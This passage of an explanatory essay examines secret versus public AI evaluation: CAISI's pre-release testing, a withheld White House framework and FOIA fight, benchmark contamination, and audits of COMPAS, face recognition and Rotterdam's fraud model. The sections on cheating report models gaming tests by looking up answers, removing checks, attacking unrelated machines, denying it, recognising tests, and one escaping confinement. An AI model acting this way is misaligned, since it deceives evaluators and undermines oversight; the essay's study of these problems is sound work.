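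A second team can check the first team's work only if the records survive. Some arrangements delete all data and code after a fixed period, and the 2024 enclave wiped itself as soon as it had sent the results. Deletion protects the people in the data, but it rules out a later check. A statistical agency can allow for one by keeping a locked copy for several years under the same rules. A company that keeps the only copy may replace the model or discard its logs before anyone asks for a second check.

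Even if a second team repeated the analysis perfectly, it would get the same wrong answer as the first if the agency had supplied incomplete records. The regulator could reduce this risk by comparing the extract with records that the agency has less opportunity to alter, such as the treasury's count of benefit payments. If the agency had left out a thousand awkward cases, the two counts wouldn't match.

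## The case for secret tests of the most capable models

To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a tester has to give it something to attack. Old and famous flaws make poor targets because the model's training data may include descriptions of them. The most informative targets are unfixed flaws in software that people still use. To score the model, the tester may also need a working attack for comparison. A criminal who obtained these test files could use them to attack real systems without any AI.

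Tests about weapons carry a similar risk. If government weapons experts wrote the questions, the wrong answers could be as useful as the right ones to someone trying to build a weapon, because they would show which approaches fail.

Publishing results can be dangerous too. Suppose a tester tries a new model on copies of ten programs that hospitals use, and the model breaks into six. If the tester names the six before their makers have fixed them, attackers learn which programs have flaws they can exploit and which model is worth stealing.

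Supporters of secrecy can add that a government can publish a secret test later but can't take back a published one. They can also argue that, where testing is voluntary, a company may stop submitting its models if it expects officials to publish embarrassing findings about an unreleased product.

### How CAISI tests models before release

In May 2026 CAISI, the US center that evaluates advanced models, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. All five companies participate voluntarily.

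Under the agreements, CAISI can test models both before and after release. Developers often supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. An ordinary version might refuse to write malicious code, so the tester would not learn whether it could. Someone who stole the model or bypassed its safeguards would not face the same refusals. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government, gives regular feedback. Developers can then improve their products, but the agreements don't require them to.

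By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The public can't tell from that count how many reports CAISI published, which models it tested, or how they performed. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

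### The framework that the White House kept to itself

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks, the first of which was to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold.

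The second was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Developers could ask whether a model under development is covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. They would choose those partners with the government. The order describes the benchmarking process, but not the framework, as classified. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for AI models.

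Ten days later the government used other powers when the Commerce Department's export control office issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the company had ninety minutes to comply. The office lifted the controls on June 30. A developer deciding that summer whether to join a voluntary framework would have had this in mind.

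On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not say what was in it. The official acknowledged it was unclassified but said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review it the next day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House had no plans to show it to anyone else.

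The public got partial accounts of the framework from the press. On August 5, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not cover models that anyone can download. The same day, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including them. Both reports may have been accurate, but outsiders couldn't check either against the framework's text.

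Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed FOIA requests with four agencies on August 7. It asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms on which they took part and the legal authority for the programme. It sued on September 1. The group said it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or the threshold.

By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 such records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*,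 it refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

### What the index of withheld records discloses

An agency that withholds records in a FOIA lawsuit normally has to list them in a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, with the exemption it relies on and its reasons. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked the agencies to say, for any record that mixed secret and releasable material, how much was secret and how it was spread through the document. With an index, a requester can dispute the secrecy of a document it has never seen. A judge who has doubts can read the document in private.

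Protect Democracy posted the government's letter and index online. The news site Bot Mutiny summarised them in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

| Record | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
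| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The exemptions work as follows:

- Exemption 1 protects information that the government has classified for national security. The letter warns of "grave damage" from disclosure.
- Exemption 3 protects information that another law makes secret. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats and shields what they share.
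- Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government says the names of trusted partners come from customer lists that it received in confidence.
- Exemption 5 protects certain internal communications. The government invokes it for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

Even this bare list shows that the framework is seven pages long and that by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, the government was telling labs which partners it had cleared. The only record the government identified on its legal authority is a draft. It identified no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, which were also part of the request. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under the same order.

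The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The government may have classified the framework after somebody asked for it, which US rules have allowed, or the framework may quote something classified, such as the threshold. But FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government says it can separate nothing, although the executive order already made the framework's purpose and basic terms public.

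Exemption 5 also looks like a poor fit for the framework. Courts have generally not let agencies treat an adopted policy as deliberation, and the government had already discussed the framework with several companies. The protection for presidential communications is broader and may be the government's better argument. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework. He told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege". As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

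### Test items

A government can keep secret its test items, methods, results, and rules for acting on the results. The argument that disclosure would be dangerous is strongest for the test items. Several critics of the framework accept this. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, another think tank, acknowledged that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, and Protect Democracy left the benchmarks out of its request.

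A government could release some test items after a few years. A test built on a software flaw, for example, poses little danger once the software maker has fixed the flaw and nearly everyone has installed the fix. Instructions for a chemical weapon remain dangerous, so test items that contain them may have to stay secret indefinitely.

Secret items can still contain mistakes. If the answer key for a weapons test is wrong, a dangerous model may look harmless, and no outsider will find the error. Examiners with security clearances could check the key, or they could run the test in a secure enclave without exposing it. Allied governments could also check each other's work. NIST lists a joint exercise by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Two such bodies could each have their experts answer a sample of the other's questions.

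### Methods

"Methods" here means only which tools the model had, how long it ran, how many attempts it got and how the testers scored it.

The danger here is smaller and easier to isolate. Testers often build software that helps a model plan an attack, run it and recover from errors, and publishing that software could help a real attacker. Disclosing that the model had 24 hours, five attempts and an isolated network would not help anyone break into a system.

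A model's failure on an agent test means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried to help it succeed. The failure is much more reassuring if experts spent a month trying than if they spent an afternoon. The testing software is also less sensitive than it may seem, since the UK already publishes Inspect, which can run a model as an agent on an isolated machine.

Governments can also say which risks they test for. In July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help build an official safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark is meant to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, and to address 31 specific risks. Automated stress tests, with human oversight, will check for false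 statements, data leaks and prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

This is only loosely comparable to the classified American process, because the Chinese centre wants a standard platform that helps companies comply with rules, while the American agencies want to know which models are good at hacking. A list of topics is also not enough to run a test, but critics can use it to point out a risk the testers have forgotten, and it gives an attacker almost no help.

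### Results

The danger of publishing test results depends on how detailed they are and when they come out. Security researchers who find a flaw customarily tell the software's maker privately, then publish the details after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. Similarly, a tester whose model broke into six of ten hospital programs could publish that figure immediately and name the programs once their makers had fixed them.

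Secret testing suits a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can fix a weakness before release. It works less well for a model that people can download, since nobody can recall the copies. CAISI's best-known public reports cover downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Attackers could already study these models freely, so the reports were probably more useful to businesses considering the models than to attackers.

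In June, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped Americans avoid unsafe products. Five months later the center had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

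The argument from danger does not justify a blanket pause, because such a pause also covers old results, results about weaknesses that developers have fixed, and results that showed nothing alarming.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how much a developer can publish about dangerous behaviour. On August 26, about six weeks after the incident, the company released a 37-page technical report explaining why its safeguards had failed. Outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own account the same day. They used about 1,300 transcripts to describe how about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy cites both reports as a model for the government. The comparison is imperfect because the attack had already happened and the victim knew about it. The government would need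 to take more care when reporting a weakness that nobody has yet exploited.

Secret results also leave the public with no way to notice political pressure. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had developed closer ties to the White House, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center also lacked a permanent director. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Chris Fall had resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST was standing in. None of this proves that anyone has altered a finding, but if an official did soften a result to help a favoured company, outsiders would have nothing to compare it with. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional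 faith" rather than verifiable evidence, a standard that would also suit the government's test results.

### Rules for acting on results

The rules determine which models the government reviews, how long a review takes, who may use a model early and what a developer can do if it disagrees. The seven-page framework presumably contains at least some of these rules. Defenders of its secrecy have cited national security and said the document is still evolving, according to The Daily Signal.

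National security is a plausible reason to withhold two details, the first of which is the exact threshold. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it and so avoid a review. However, the executive order lets officials share their assessments with developers, who are best placed to do this. Keeping the threshold from everyone else does little to stop them, and secret test items are probably a better defence.

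The other is the list of trusted partners. Thieves could use it to learn which organisations hold a powerful model before its general release, and some of those organisations may be easier to steal from than the developer. But early access can be worth a lot of money, so favouritism is a real risk. The government could withhold the names and still publish its criteria for choosing partners and how many are hospitals, banks or software companies. Competitors and journalists could then at least ask whether the choices fit the criteria.

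The argument from danger gives little reason to keep the rest secret. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how a company applies for a review, whether it can appeal, or which law gives the government its authority. Chilson made the same distinction: "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The chance that the document will change is also a weak reason for secrecy, since agencies regularly publish drafts and revise them.

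Secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme less effective. A small developer that hasn't seen the terms can't decide whether to join. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the scheme could have gaps if major developers stayed out or the criteria were too narrow. While the participants and criteria remain secret, the public can't tell whether either problem exists.

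## Does publishing a test make its scores unreliable?

Most government tests contain nothing dangerous, so the main reason to withhold them is that publication might make their scores unreliable. Some models score almost no higher on a public test than on an equivalent new one, but others have scored up to 16 points higher. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether a model benefited from the test being public.

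### How a model comes to know the answers

Test items can enter a model's training data. The earlier example was a chatbot that could answer 60% of questions and had memorised 30% of the test, which raised its score to 72%. In general, if a model's true accuracy is p and it has memorised a random share c of the items,

expected score = p + c(1 − p)

The second term is the inflation, and it is smaller for strong models. A chatbot that would score 95% without memorisation gains only 1.5 points from memorising 30% of the items. The formula assumes that the memorised items are of average difficulty. If a chatbot with a true accuracy of 60% had memorised 30% of the items, all of which it would otherwise get wrong, it would score 90%.

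Developers can also tune a model to a test without using any of its items, by training it on similar questions, teaching it the expected answer format or guessing what the scorer rewards. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this "benchmaxxing" in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, and use "benchleaking" for cases where the items themselves get into the training data. A tuned model may do well on the familiar kind of question but much worse when the question's form changes slightly.

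Finally, an agent with internet access can look up the answers during the test. The formula still applies, with c as the share of items whose answers it finds.

### Freshly written copies of old tests

One way to measure how publishing a test affects its scores is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, then compare a model's scores on the old and new sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Accuracy on the new set was up to 8% lower, and several model families did worse on it at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to show larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was one of the causes. But the most advanced models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the worst-affected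 families could solve many of the new problems. Some later papers, including *NitiBench+* (2026), which presents a Thai law benchmark, cite a larger drop of 13%.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another experiment from 2024, in which researchers wrote a new question-answering benchmark to match a public one. The new benchmark had to pass four statistical checks of whether it was indistinguishable from the original. Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public version.

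Those models are now obsolete, but recent ones show a similar gap. MaxxBench, a benchmark released in October 2026, makes small changes to 89 programming tasks from an existing public test and updates the correct solutions to match. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have caused some of the drop by making the tasks harder for any model. The comparison covered only two models, and both fell by similar amounts, which could result from harder tasks or from earlier exposure to the public test.

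### Models that recite the test

Qin and colleagues found more direct evidence in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave four such models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model continue writing after its answer. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the correct answer, and none of this was in the input.

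Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of the problems, which is very hard to explain unless the model had trained on the text.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The DeepSeek and Tencent models lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points, although they were scored on the same public tests.

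Marking leaked items wrong is a harsh correction, because a model might have solved many of them anyway. The published figures also allow a calculation of how ERNIE did on the items it did not recite:

| Benchmark | Items recited | Original score | Score with recited items marked wrong | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
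| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

On this evidence, ERNIE is far better at programming than a score of 3.7% suggests. If its true accuracy at school maths is 86%, its original score was about five points too high. But it may also have memorised items that it did not recite, in which case the figures in the last column are too high as well. Only a newly written test could show whether this happened.

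The table also shows that the formula can overestimate scores, since a model that can recite an answer in one setting doesn't always use it in another. With a true accuracy of 86% and 80% of the items memorised, ERNIE should have scored about 97% on GSM8K, but it scored 91%.

Assistants also show signs of having seen test material. Terminal-Bench tests agents on computer tasks. In 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated scoring rules that were not in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge produced these counts, and some of the rules may be guessable. In one case, the model correctly listed the range of notes allowed for each voice in a choral piece, but music textbooks give similar ranges.

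### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source Python software. A model receives a description of the bug and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. Developers widely used the benchmark to measure programming ability from August 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same.

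OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is contamination. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to test what they had memorized. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or verbatim details of the problem, for at least some problems.

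The second reason is that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes for bugs other than the one described.

That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

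The two problems make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original repair can supply the unmentioned function name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. In one of them, its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that contained the missing detail. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of any model's score came from memory.

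Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The contamination came partly from publication and partly from the choice of material, since the repairs were online before anyone made a test from them. A government that built a secret test from public material would have the same problem. Publication also let anyone examine the faulty tests, though 18 months passed before anyone documented how many there were, and doing so took a large company's engineers.

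### Answers found during the test

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, late 2025) describes unintended solutions that CAISI found when it searched its own test records. In Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 found the answer online in three cases and o3, an older model, did so in one. On 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied the fix from a newer version of the software. Another model passed five problems by removing checks from the code or writing special cases for the tests.

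These numbers are small, since five problems out of 498 add only one point to a score. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but that attempts were much more common. CAISI's software could have missed some cases.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, which range from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Common methods included searching for solutions online and attacking computers that were not part of the test. AISI reviews records by hand before it publishes results and believes no undetected cheating has inflated them. An evaluator without the staff to do this could easily publish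 a score that is too high. Evaluators can't rely on asking the models instead, because the models did not consistently admit to cheating.

A tester can prevent many lookups by cutting off the internet. But Chivers reported in Semafor that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped its confinement during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online. If agents need the internet to install software, the tester has to block particular sites or review the records afterwards. CAISI recommends using AI tools for this review, because reading every record takes too long and spot checks can miss rare cheating.

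Keeping a test's tasks private doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the scoring system. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which includes private tasks, agents must exploit a specific software flaw. GPT-4o passed one task without using the flaw, by sending random data until the target stopped responding. Researchers at UC Berkeley have studied the same weakness in public benchmarks, according to R&D World. When scoring software is public, agents can look for loopholes in it, but outsiders can also find and report them.

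### Where publication has made little difference

*IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models for robots and similar devices, compares the models' scores on the original tests with their scores on versions that leave out items that overlapped with the training data. On most benchmarks the difference was within 2.5 points, and on several the models did slightly better without those items. The developer has an interest in finding little difference, but usually only a model's developer can search its training data.

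*GIM* (2026) presents a benchmark with 615 items to release and 205 to withhold. Across 47 model configurations, scores on the two parts had a correlation of about 0.97. The researchers ran the models before releasing any items, so this shows only that the two parts were well matched at the start, not whether publishing items affects scores. The match will make any later gap between the two parts easier to interpret.

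*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, shows what can go wrong without such a match. The 28 models tested scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 withheld ones. The paper rightly doesn't treat this as a test of contamination, since the public questions may be harder. If they are, a future model that had memorised a few of them could score the same on both parts and appear uncontaminated. With so few public questions, chance alone could also produce a gap of up to 18 points in either direction for a single model with 70% accuracy.

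### Withheld tests can mislead too

Withholding a test doesn't stop a developer from submitting many versions of a model and keeping the luckiest score, which is why NIST limits submissions to its face recognition tests. The gain is larger on a short test. With 500 items and a true accuracy of 70%, each score has a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points

If the scores are independent, the best score among 20 equally good versions will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the true accuracy, or about 3.8 points (1.87 × 2.05). On a withheld test of 100 items, the best score would be about 8.6 points too high.

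Versions of the same model tend to fail the same questions, which reduces the inflation from picking the best score. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 versions would score about 1.9 points too high on the 500-item test. *NitiBench+* cites an audit that found companies had tested dozens of private variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published the best result. Limiting submissions prevents this better than keeping the test secret.

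Repeated use also makes a secret test less reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a private copy of a public benchmark loses its protection if developers use it repeatedly while building an agent, or if the tester distributes it widely to companies. Models also increasingly recognise tests, including withheld ones. In one trial, recognition rates ranged from 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro to 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

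### What a single try hides

Even an uncontaminated score may not give users the information they need. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

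The usual score is the chance of a correct answer on a single try. The researchers also calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The two scores can be far apart. If a model answers a question correctly on five of six tries, its single-try score is 83%, but its chance of four correct answers is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers avoid the wrong one.

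The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. The difference may not matter to someone who can check each answer and ask again, but it should matter a lot to a benefits office whose chatbot answers the same question thousands of times in slightly different words.

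These figures don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and they weren't required to get 16 right in a row.

The variants also show that knowing an old question can make a model worse at a new one, an effect the memorisation formula leaves out. In about 8% of wrong answers, models had answered the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle in which the researchers had changed a key detail.

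A tester can report consistency without releasing any items. It needs only to run each question several times and publish both figures.

### Remedies for worn-out tests

Many test-makers now publish one part of a test and withhold the rest. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept 432 back. Outsiders can check the public part for mistakes, and a model that scores much higher on it than on the withheld part has probably seen the public questions. But this comparison is weak evidence unless both parts are large. With 500 questions in each part and a true accuracy of 70%, chance can easily produce a gap of five points, while training on a tenth of the public questions would raise a model's public score by only three. Test-makers should also record the gap for some models before releasing any questions, as the GIM researchers did.

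NitiBench+ has 498 public items, a withheld section for its leaderboard and a third part, a reserve that the makers could use if the withheld section leaked. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests translation and grammar in several languages, releases only examples that are not part of the live test. This is safer, but outsiders can't use the examples to find mistakes in the live test.

Another remedy is to generate variants of the questions by changing names, numbers or details, so that a memorised answer is often wrong. This is easy for arithmetic, where software can also work out the new answers, but other subjects need careful human checking. After Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that too few people could solve, they had 251 groups left. They rejected another 115 because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the task.

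Rotating in new items each round protects against both memorisation and online lookups. The drawbacks are the same as for retiring a test set, though repeating some items makes scores from different rounds easier to compare. The rounds would also have to be fairly short. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that the typical developer raises its best score on a given benchmark every 2.5 to 3.3 months, so it will test about four improved models on a set used for a year.

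In delayed release, the tester publishes old items once it has replaced them. A model whose training ended before the release can't have memorised those items, so they can still be used to test it as long as it can't go online.

Technical protections are easy to add but depend on people cooperating. OpenAI recommends putting test files behind a password and including canary strings, distinctive codes that let developers find the files in their training data and remove them. Neither helps if someone posts the questions elsewhere without the code, or if a developer chooses not to filter. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues for releasing tests in a form from which models can't learn. That would be a great improvement, but outsiders who want to check the answers need a readable version, which could leak.

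For a government test without personal or dangerous material, the best approach seems to be to publish a substantial sample, withhold the rest while it is in use, and release it later. This takes more work than publishing everything at once, because somebody has to keep writing questions, but outsiders can eventually check the whole test, and developers can't prepare for the part still in use.

### What a known test is still good for

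Contamination mostly makes scores too high, so it matters most to someone who wants to show that a system is good. A failure on a public test is still informative, because the developer had the chance to prepare the model for it and can't blame an unfamiliar test. An outsider should first check that the question is sound, since the answer key may be wrong, as it often was for the problems OpenAI reviewed.

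A published test can also show whether an update has broken something. If a ministry's chatbot correctly explained a deadline last month and gets it wrong today, that is a real failure even though the question is public. Passing is weaker evidence, because the developer may have corrected that one answer and left similar mistakes in place. An outsider can check for such mistakes by asking about a different deadline.

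Records of what a system has already done are even less likely to become unreliable when published. If the benefits agency publishes how many honest claimants its fraud model flagged last year, retraining the model can't change that number.

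## What released data and tests show about systems in use

Outsiders have used released records to show that courts, cities and a national grants agency relied on systems that treated groups of people unequally. Governments rarely chose to publish the most revealing material. Outsiders got it through records requests, press coverage that forced an inquiry and, in Rotterdam, a mistake in a web page. Some authorities then stopped using their systems, though publicity was not always the reason.

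### COMPAS and the Florida records

COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County. The law required the sheriff to release the scores whether or not Northpointe agreed. ProPublica then checked public records to see which defendants the police had arrested again within two years.

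| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, of those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low risk, of those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, of those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the errors in the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label meant much the same for both groups, since similar shares of the people who received it reoffended.

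Both calculations were sound. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they pull apart:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

In ProPublica's data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of the people a tool flagged went on to reoffend, and the tool missed 40% of reoffenders. Its false positive rate would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. An imperfect tool can't equalise all three figures as long as the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

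Academics also criticised ProPublica's audit. Zaccour and colleagues think such disputes are largely caused by limited access, which seems only partly right for COMPAS. Access to the formula would have settled how the tool worked, but the two sides mainly disagreed about which kind of error matters.

ProPublica published its data and code, and in 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found a mistake in them. ProPublica had meant to include only people it could follow for two years. It applied this rule to people with no new arrest but not to those who had reoffended, so the file contained too many reoffenders. The overall reoffending rate came out at 45% instead of 36%. The mistake did not affect the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, but it made the figures in the last row of the table too high. Many researchers had used the file by then, and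 the mistake would probably remain undiscovered if the data had not been public.

Even the corrected file records arrests, not crimes. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will appear to reoffend more often, and more careful data processing can't fix that.

The practical consequences were modest. Two months after ProPublica's article, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges go on using COMPAS but required a written warning that studies had raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

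### A government benchmark with few dark-skinned women

IJB-A is a set of photographs and videos of 500 people that the US government released in 2015 for testing face recognition. Because it was public, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru could label the people's skin types. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they reported that about 80% had lighter skin and 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

A test with so few people from one group can hide a serious fault. If software misjudged 35% of darker-skinned women and nobody else, its overall error rate on IJB-A would be only 1.5%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. About 21% of them were darker-skinned women, so the same software's overall error rate would be about 7.5%.

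"Gender Shades", a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. Each company's software misjudged at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two more companies.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first study | Follow-up |
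|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The publicity very likely helped, since all three named companies improved a great deal in little more than a year, while two competitors, Amazon and Kairos, still had error rates similar to the named companies' earlier ones. But the first round did not include Amazon or Kairos, so they may have improved too. The follow-up also reused the original portraits, and the named companies knew how the researchers had built the test. New photographs would have given stronger evidence that the improvement extended beyond that test. The portraits were also good official photographs of members of parliament, and the software may do worse on a blurred picture from a street camera.

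These results are now history, since they describe software from 2017 and 2018.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to pick welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports (2023) and its partners made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries to obtain systems like it. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over the model itself, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023).

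Rotterdam released the code, the list of variables and its own performance reports in response to the first request. It released the trained model only after about a year of negotiation. It refused to release the training data because of privacy and instead sent a web page with a chart of each variable. The page's source code contained the actual rows of training data for roughly 12,700 people, without names or postcodes. The city said that this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data. The journalists consulted privacy experts and lawyers, and decided to keep it until they had published.

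The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It had 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions such as whether the person is a woman, and combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average. Some only had to show documents, but investigators visited others at home, going through their laundry and counting toothbrushes.

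To isolate the effect of a single characteristic, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data. In one copy everybody was a man, and in the other everybody was a woman, with all other details unchanged. The journalists ran both copies through the model and compared how many people landed in the top tenth of scores. They found that

- women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the top tenth;
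- people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch; and
- a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man.

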